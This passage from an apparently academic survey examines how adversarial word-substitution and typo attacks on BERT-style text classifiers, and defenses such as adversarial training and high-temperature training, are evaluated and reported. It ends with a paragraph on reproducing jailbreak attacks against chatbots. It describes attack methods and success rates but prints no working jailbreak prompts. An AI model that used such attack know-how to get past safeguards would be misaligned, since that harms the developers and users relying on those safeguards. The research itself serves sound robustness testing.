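Li and colleagues' benchmark came out three years earlier and has no calibration step, so it is unclear how much of FreeLB++'s lead under TextFooler would remain if one were added.

### Stored texts and fresh attacks

Researchers also test defenses in two ways that sound alike. Some attack the undefended model once, store the altered texts and see how many the defended model classifies correctly, as Ren and colleagues did when they introduced PWWS. Others attack the defended model afresh, so that the search responds to that model's own scores. Si and colleagues found both methods in the literature and had to email some authors to learn which method they had used.

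Si and colleagues compared the two methods using a control with no defense. They fine-tuned BERT, attacked it and stored the resulting texts. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler in percent. SST-2 is another set of sentences from film reviews.

| Model | SST-2, stored texts | SST-2, fresh attack | IMDB, stored texts | IMDB, fresh attack |
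|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| New seed, first run | 45.4 | 3.5 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| New seed, second run | 45.8 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 2.5 |

On stored adversarial IMDB texts, changing the model's random seed appears to improve robustness by 73 points, but it gives no benefit against a fresh attack. This is probably because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so many of its texts barely fool the model they were made for. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" left BERT only 50.4 percent confident in the wrong label. A second model with slightly different parameters can easily classify such a text correctly.

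Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used both methods on a real defense. They trained BERT on examples from A2T, a fast attack they had designed for the purpose, and generated new examples before each round of adversarial training. Then they tested the result with TextFooler:

| Data set | Success rate on ordinary BERT, fresh attack (%) | Success rate on defended BERT, fresh attack (%) | Stored texts that defended BERT classifies correctly (%) |
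|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 66.0 | 94.0 |
| MR | 91.6 | 90.6 | 57.6 |
| Yelp | 55.9 | 57.9 | 87.2 |
| SNLI | 97.5 | 92.2 | 42.0 |

All the stored texts had fooled an ordinary BERT, so the baseline for the last column is zero. On Yelp the defended model classifies 87.2 percent of them correctly, but a fresh attack succeeds slightly more often than it did against the undefended model. On IMDB the defense brings a real gain of 19 points, far less than one would expect from the 94 percent on stored texts. Judging by the control from Si and colleagues, retraining without any defense might have produced most of that 94 percent.

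Stored adversarial texts are useful for testing whether an attacker who cannot query the defended model could succeed with texts made for another model. Testing the defense against an attacker who can query the model requires running a new attack on it.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adding adversarial examples to the training data is the oldest and simplest defense, but early papers disagree about whether it works. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data and reported that accuracy under attack rose from 11.5 to 18.7 percent on MR and from 4.0 to 8.3 percent on SNLI. Alzantot and colleagues had earlier added 1,000 examples from the genetic attack to IMDB's 25,000 training reviews and found no benefit on the test set. Their retrained LSTM classified nearly all of the added examples correctly, so it had learned those texts without becoming harder to attack.

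Morris and colleagues trained BERT on MR with five random seeds for each set of examples. On average, neither TextFooler's examples nor TFAdjusted's changed its robustness significantly, but accuracy under attack varied a good deal from seed to seed, and even between epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and seen an increase in robustness by chance.

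Sampling error alone would not explain the 7.2-point increase on MR, which is more than twice the margin of error for 1,000 reviews. But that margin does not cover differences between training runs, where Morris and colleagues found the variation.

Later results do not all point the same way:

- Li and colleagues found that augmentation doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, from 19.1 to 38.6 percent.
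- Si and colleagues measured a rise from 3.0 to 9.0 percent for BERT on SST-2, but only from 1.6 to 3.1 percent on IMDB. With RoBERTa and PWWS, augmentation lowered accuracy on both data sets.
- Yoo and Qi averaged over three seeds and found a clear gain on IMDB and almost none on MR, the data set on which Morris and colleagues had also found none.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from testing a defense with the attack that supplied its training examples. Yoo and Qi's training on A2T examples cut A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9 to 12.7 percent, a fall of 70 percent, while TextFooler's rate fell by 22 percent. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on DeepWordBug's misspellings, its accuracy rose by 17 points under DeepWordBug and by less than 5 under TextFooler. Training on an attack's examples seems to help most against that attack, with a smaller and less reliable benefit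 against others.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended the 2021 benchmark to six data sets and newer defenses. Wang and Lin attacked entire test sets instead of samples and used TextAttack's default settings, which don't limit how many words TextFooler can change or how many queries it can make. The table shows some of their accuracy results under TextFooler, in percent.

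| Training | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, MR | DeBERTa, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| PGD | 8.7 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Label smoothing (less certain training labels) | 12.3 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| High temperature during training | 41.6 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 47.8 |

FreeLB gains very little here. Across three classifiers and four data sets, it changed accuracy under TextFooler by less than 3 points in ten of twelve cases, and lowered it in three of those ten. Raina and colleagues, also using TextAttack's defaults, measured a gain of under 2 points for DeBERTa on MR. In the 2021 benchmark, FreeLB had gained 12.5 points on AG News, and 26.7 when ε was set to 1, which allows larger shifts. Wang and Lin also set ε to 1, though with only five steps. The data sets differ, so the looser attack can't account for the whole difference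 in gains, but the difference is what one would expect if the benchmark's caps on the attack had made FreeLB look more effective than it is.

Reported accuracy for undefended models also differs between studies. On MR, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler is 9.9 percent in Wang and Lin's results and 17.8 percent in Raina and colleagues', although both used the same toolkit with default settings. That gap is larger than most of the gains from FreeLB and PGD, so a defense has to be compared with a baseline from the same study.

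Training at a high temperature scores far higher than anything else in the table. Raina and colleagues proposed it as a way to gain real robustness, because it pushes the logits of different labels further apart and an attack must then shift them more to flip the label. But a model trained this way and run at the normal temperature is also extremely confident, which interferes with an attack's search. Raina and colleagues therefore calibrated their models before attacking them, and the gain for DeBERTa on MR was 8 points, from 18.8 to 26.8 percent. Wang and Lin report a gain of 38 points on the same data and describe no calibration step. The two gains are not strictly comparable, since Wang and Lin used a training temperature of 10 and Raina and colleagues used 200, but much of the larger gain may be illusory.

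Wang and Lin's own variant does slightly better still, with 43.3 percent for BERT on SST-2. It adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty, but they write in one place that greater uncertainty lowers the temperature and in another that it raises it. Their formula raises it, and with two labels the temperature can only vary between 10 and about 10.35. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to check the code to find out which rule produced the results.

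Recent papers also use different sets of attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares a new defense with eleven others on BERT, but only under TextFooler. On smaller models, it uses three attacks but compares the defense with only four others. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting altered texts, uses TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. Wang and Lin chose TextFooler and TextBugger, partly because TextAttack and OpenAttack include hardly any attacks published after 2020. TextFooler, which dates from 2019, is the only attack that all three papers use on BERT-type models.

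## Reporting results so that others can reproduce them

The defense FreeLB did much better in the 2021 benchmark than in Wang and Lin's tests, and it is impossible to tell why from the published numbers. Several groups have proposed rules for running and reporting attacks so that readers do not have to guess at the reasons for such differences.

### Changing one part at a time

Morris and colleagues ask researchers to keep new search methods separate from new constraints. A researcher who has invented both can still publish both, but needs to run the old and new searches under both the old and new constraints, which makes four runs. Morris and colleagues see mixing the two as part of a wider habit in machine learning, where papers change several things at once and leave the source of the improvement unclear.

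Yoo and colleagues add that a new search must be compared with the method it is meant to beat in that method's search space. This stops authors from choosing a space that suits their own search. By this standard, even the test by Morris and colleagues is incomplete, because they did not run the two searches under the genetic attack's constraints. Yoo and colleagues credit the papers on PWWS and PSO with keeping the search space constant, but object that both compared only a few searches.

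They also want papers to report how much computation a search takes, because the best search method depends on what the adversarial examples are for. Someone who generates them for training needs many quickly and may prefer a faster attack even if it fails more often.

For defenses, Li and colleagues propose that later studies follow their benchmark's rules: the four limits on the attacker, separate synonym lists for attacker and defender, and averaged logits instead of votes.

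Li and colleagues report the average number of queries alongside accuracy and success rate, which can distinguish defenses that score similarly on the other two measures. On AG News, data augmentation and RanMASK gave almost the same accuracy under TextFooler, but the attack used an average of 405 queries against the augmented model and 583 against RanMASK. RanMASK also requires more computation from the defender, because it classifies 100 masked copies of a story to answer each query.

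### Scores at several degrees of change

These rules still produce one success rate per attack, in which a text with one changed letter counts as much as one with half its letters changed. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) propose testing a classifier at several fixed degrees of change instead. For deliberate typos, the degree is the number of changed characters divided by the length of the text. For synonyms, it is the share of words changed, and for rewritten sentences, it is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new sentence vectors.

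They take 1,000 texts and generate at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree of change. They then compute two scores. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the classifier gets every version right. The average score is the share of versions it gets right, averaged over all the texts. They do this once with random changes and once with changes targeted at the words that most affect the classifier's output.

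The table shows results for typos in SST-2 film reviews, with RoBERTa as the victim model. For the last column, three people judged 50 successful altered texts at each degree.

| Characters changed (%) | Random, average | Random, worst case | Targeted, average | Targeted, worst case | Texts judged valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | – |
| 5 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 96 |
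| 10 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 94 |
| 30 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 | 26 |
| 50 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 48.9 | 7.3 | 6 |

The worst-case scores for random typos convert to ordinary success rates of 63 percent when 5 percent of the characters change, 86 percent when 10 percent change, and over 99 percent when 30 percent change. A paper could report any of these as the success rate of a typo attack on RoBERTa. The highest would mean very little, because people accepted only about a quarter of the texts with 30 percent of the characters changed.

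The average score is closer to what an ordinary user would experience. RoBERTa correctly labels nine in ten texts with 5 percent random typos, but an attacker who can try a hundred versions of a text usually finds one it mislabels. Generating more versions can only lower the worst-case score, so a paper that reports this score has to state how many versions were generated.

Targeted typos do more damage than random ones on average but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues think this is because targeting restricts the attack to certain words, which leaves a smaller search space.

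To get a single figure, they combine the scores in order from the most heavily changed texts to the least:

V_t = β · V_{t−1} + (1 − β) · θ_t,

where θ_t is the score at degree t and β is 0.5. Half the weight therefore falls on the score at 5 percent and a quarter on the score at 10 percent. For random typos, the final average score is 82.7 and the final worst-case score is 21.4.

Anyone who reimplements this should check two details. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily changed texts, but in their formula it puts less. They also write that V starts at the score for the most heavily changed texts. That rule gives an average score of 83.1, but starting from zero gives the published 82.7. This small difference comes from the same kind of mismatch between description and calculation that TextAttack's developers found in TextFooler.

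The weighting assumes that light changes are mostly valid. This holds for typos but not for synonyms. With synonyms, people accepted only 44 percent of the successful texts when 5 percent of the words had changed, and 14 percent when half the words had changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could use human ratings as the weights, which would handle this problem better than a fixed β.

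They also object to applying one similarity threshold to every kind of attack. A filter might reject a review that contains "chancs" and "takke", although any reader would understand it. When they tried to predict which altered texts people would accept, the degree of change worked better than USE similarity, grammar errors or perplexity.

### What the conference checklist leaves out

Authors who submit to the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) already have to complete a checklist about their experiments. In the current version, from the association's reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, they report hyperparameters and the versions and settings of existing software packages. They must also say whether a result comes from a single run or an average, and give the full instructions shown to human raters.

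The checklist suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals, which remain usable when a success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. For TextFooler's 100 successes on 100 IMDB reviews, the 95 percent interval runs from 96.4 to 100 percent.

None of the questions mentions similarity thresholds, the text a filter compares against, the query budget, the rule for counting queries or the denominator of the success rate. A careful answer to the question about packages would include the thresholds, since they are parameters of the toolkit. But authors need only answer "yes" and give the section where the information appears, so they may think that naming TextAttack is enough. The older *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) asked for a clear definition of the evaluation measure, which would cover the denominator.

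Some evidence suggests that checklist questions change what authors report. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses and found that authors reported hyperparameters and summary statistics more often after the ACL conferences introduced a checklist in 2020. Starting with EMNLP 2025, accepted papers include their completed checklists as an appendix, so readers can see the answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

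### A reporting table for one TextFooler run

The table below combines the proposals with the settings that changed results in the reruns. The right-hand column describes one run from Morris and colleagues, in which TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 91.1 percent of MR reviews. They say they used TextFooler's constraints and search, so the attack settings come from TextAttack's recipe. "Not given" means that the paper's main text omits the information.

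| Field | Why a reader needs it | TextFooler against BERT on MR |
|---|---|---|
| Victim checkpoint and clean accuracy | Two BERTs trained on the same data can differ by several points under one attack | BERT fine-tuned on MR; checkpoint and accuracy not given |
| Inputs and random seed | Sample size sets the margin of error; the seed lets others draw the same texts | 1,000 reviews; seed not given |
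| Transformation and candidate count | More candidates make a larger search space | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
| Word threshold, with metric and embeddings | It had the largest effect on TFAdjusted's success rate | Cosine ≥ 0.5, counter-fitted embeddings |
| Text threshold, with metric, encoder, window and comparison text | The same number can allow very different changes | USE, angular ≥ 0.841; 15-word window; compared with previous version; shorter texts exempt |
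| Other rules | They decide which words the attack may touch | Same part of speech, but nouns and verbs may swap; no stop words; each word changed once |
| Ranking and search | A better search finds more of the permitted examples | Importance by deletion; greedy |
| Query budget | The best search depends on it | No limit |
| Query counting rule | Leaving out failures can make an attack look cheap | Average of 77.0; rule not given |
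| Denominator | Counting misclassified inputs lowers the rate | Not stated with the result |
| Human check | Automatic filters miss changes of meaning | None for this run; TextFooler's MR texts averaged 3.37 out of 5 in another experiment |
| Toolkit version | Defaults and encoders can change | TextAttack v0.2.10, from a note with the code |
| Released outputs | Others can rate the texts again or run a paired test | Code and data sets released; altered texts not mentioned |

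Readers can sometimes infer a missing detail. If this BERT was roughly as accurate as the one that Jin and colleagues attacked, it classified about 86 percent of the reviews correctly. The success rate could not then be 91.1 percent of all 1,000 reviews, so Morris and colleagues probably divided by the number classified correctly. A completed table for each run would also show why the paper's other figure for this attack is 86.6 percent.

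Many papers reduce all this to one sentence, such as "TextFooler achieves a success rate of 91.1 percent against BERT on MR". That sentence names a type of victim model and a data set, so it partly fills two of the thirteen fields and leaves the other eleven blank. Adding "with the unmodified recipe in TextAttack v0.2.10" would fill seven of them, because the recipe fixes the transformation, both thresholds, the other rules and the search, and sets no query limit.

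A fuller claim is not much longer, as this example with invented counts shows: "Of 1,000 MR test reviews drawn with seed 0, the classifier labelled 850 correctly, and the unmodified TextFooler recipe in TextAttack v0.2.10 flipped 774 of these (91.1 percent)." The authors would still have to identify the checkpoint, explain how they counted queries, report any human check and release the altered texts.

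The full table can go in an appendix. Releasing the altered texts is probably the most valuable addition, because others can then run checks that the original authors did not think of. Chiang and Lee could sort thousands of replacements by word sense only because other researchers had published their adversarial examples.

### What three recent papers report

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice. All three use word-level attacks, but only Wang and Lin's is an ordinary study of text classifiers. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common good reporting is.

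Wang and Lin report that they ran TextAttack with its default settings on whole test sets. This fills several reporting fields, because anyone who knows the toolkit version can look up most of the attack settings, and using the whole test set means there is no sampling seed to report.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attack models that rank search results or score a chatbot's answers. They state these settings for their word-level attacks:

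- **Search:** a beam of 16 texts, with 16 new candidates for each, for at most 512 steps. This allows up to about 131,000 scored candidates per input.
- **Source of replacements:** for one of the attacks, the language model ModernBERT-large.
- **Success:** an irrelevant passage must rank first, or a rejected answer must score higher than the preferred one.
- **Counting rule:** a failed attack counts as 512 steps in the average.

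The counting rule avoids the bias of averaging only over successes. Tamber and colleagues also release their code and models. They warn that an attack with a small budget can make a model look more robust than it is, which is a good reason to require papers to report the budget.

Bethany and colleagues state their ten-query limit, what the attacker can see, and the checks that each rewritten claim must pass. They even give the temperature schedule, which controls how varied the rewriting language model's output is. They report a 95 percent margin of error of 4.3 points, which corresponds to a sample of about 500 claims at a success rate of 40 percent.

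Their formula counts an attack as successful if the system's answer differs from the correct label. A claim the system already got wrong would meet that condition without any attack, so readers also need to know whether the denominator includes such claims.

### The costs of a fixed standard

A benchmark that standardizes attack settings as well as reporting makes results easier to compare, but it can preserve bad choices. The 2021 benchmark and Wang and Lin's 2025 default settings inherited TextFooler's 2019 text threshold through TextAttack's recipe, even though human ratings had cast doubt on the threshold in 2020. Each later group had a reason to keep it, because changing it would have made their results harder to compare with earlier work.

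A single standard may also suit only one kind of threat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, argues that a study's purpose should determine its method. Testing a spam filter's defense against attackers who cannot access the underlying model requires a different method from studying how badly a self-driving car's vision system could fail. A standard that required a grammar check, for instance, would not suit tests involving the spammers and abusive commenters discussed earlier.

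Researchers may also tune their defenses to the benchmark. Li and colleagues varied the number of training steps for FreeLB++ and measured its accuracy under the same three attacks that the benchmark uses for its ranking. Accuracy on unaltered texts was highest at 5 steps, but accuracy under attack peaked at 30, the number they used on AG News. They say they tuned their settings on separate development texts, so they did not necessarily fit the defense to the test texts, but the chosen setting may still suit those three attacks better than others.

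Image researchers have faced the same problem. *RobustBench* (2020) describes a public ranking of image classifiers that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. Its organisers feared that new defenses would adapt to that set, so they also accept outside results from adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a specific defense. A text benchmark could do the same, for example by accepting label-only attacks on defenses that count votes.

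Most of these objections apply to fixed values, not to full reporting. The reporting table requires authors to state the settings they used, but it does not prescribe a cosine of 0.5 or a budget of 50 queries per word. Someone who disagrees with a threshold can then change it and rerun the attack. Within one study, the attacks or defenses still need common settings, and running them at two or three thresholds would show whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

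Thorough evaluation takes more computing time. Chen and colleagues' method needs at least 700,000 altered texts to test one kind of change at seven levels on 1,000 inputs. Completing the reporting table takes almost no work by comparison, apart from the human check, because researchers must already have chosen every other setting to run the attack.

### The same problem in jailbreak research

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developers trained it to refuse, has similar trouble with reproducibility. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to reimplement 30 published attacks, eight of them from the paper alone, and ran each under settings matched as closely as possible to the original. The rerun success rates were on average only 0.26 points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16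 points below to 20 above, and the average gap in either direction was 5.7 points. The overall average is near zero partly because, when a rerun fell more than 10 points short, Fang and colleagues tried once to repair the code and kept the new version if it did at least as well. They made no such correction when a rerun came out too high. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that correcting how the software split text into tokens, the units that a language model processes, raised measured success by up to 28 percent with the same model, data and attack. The toolkit saves every setting and the exact tokens sent to the model, because some chat templates insert the current date and so change the input from one day to the next. It also counts the effort spent finding a prompt separately from the effort spent sampling answers to it, since an attack can require little of one and a lot of the other.
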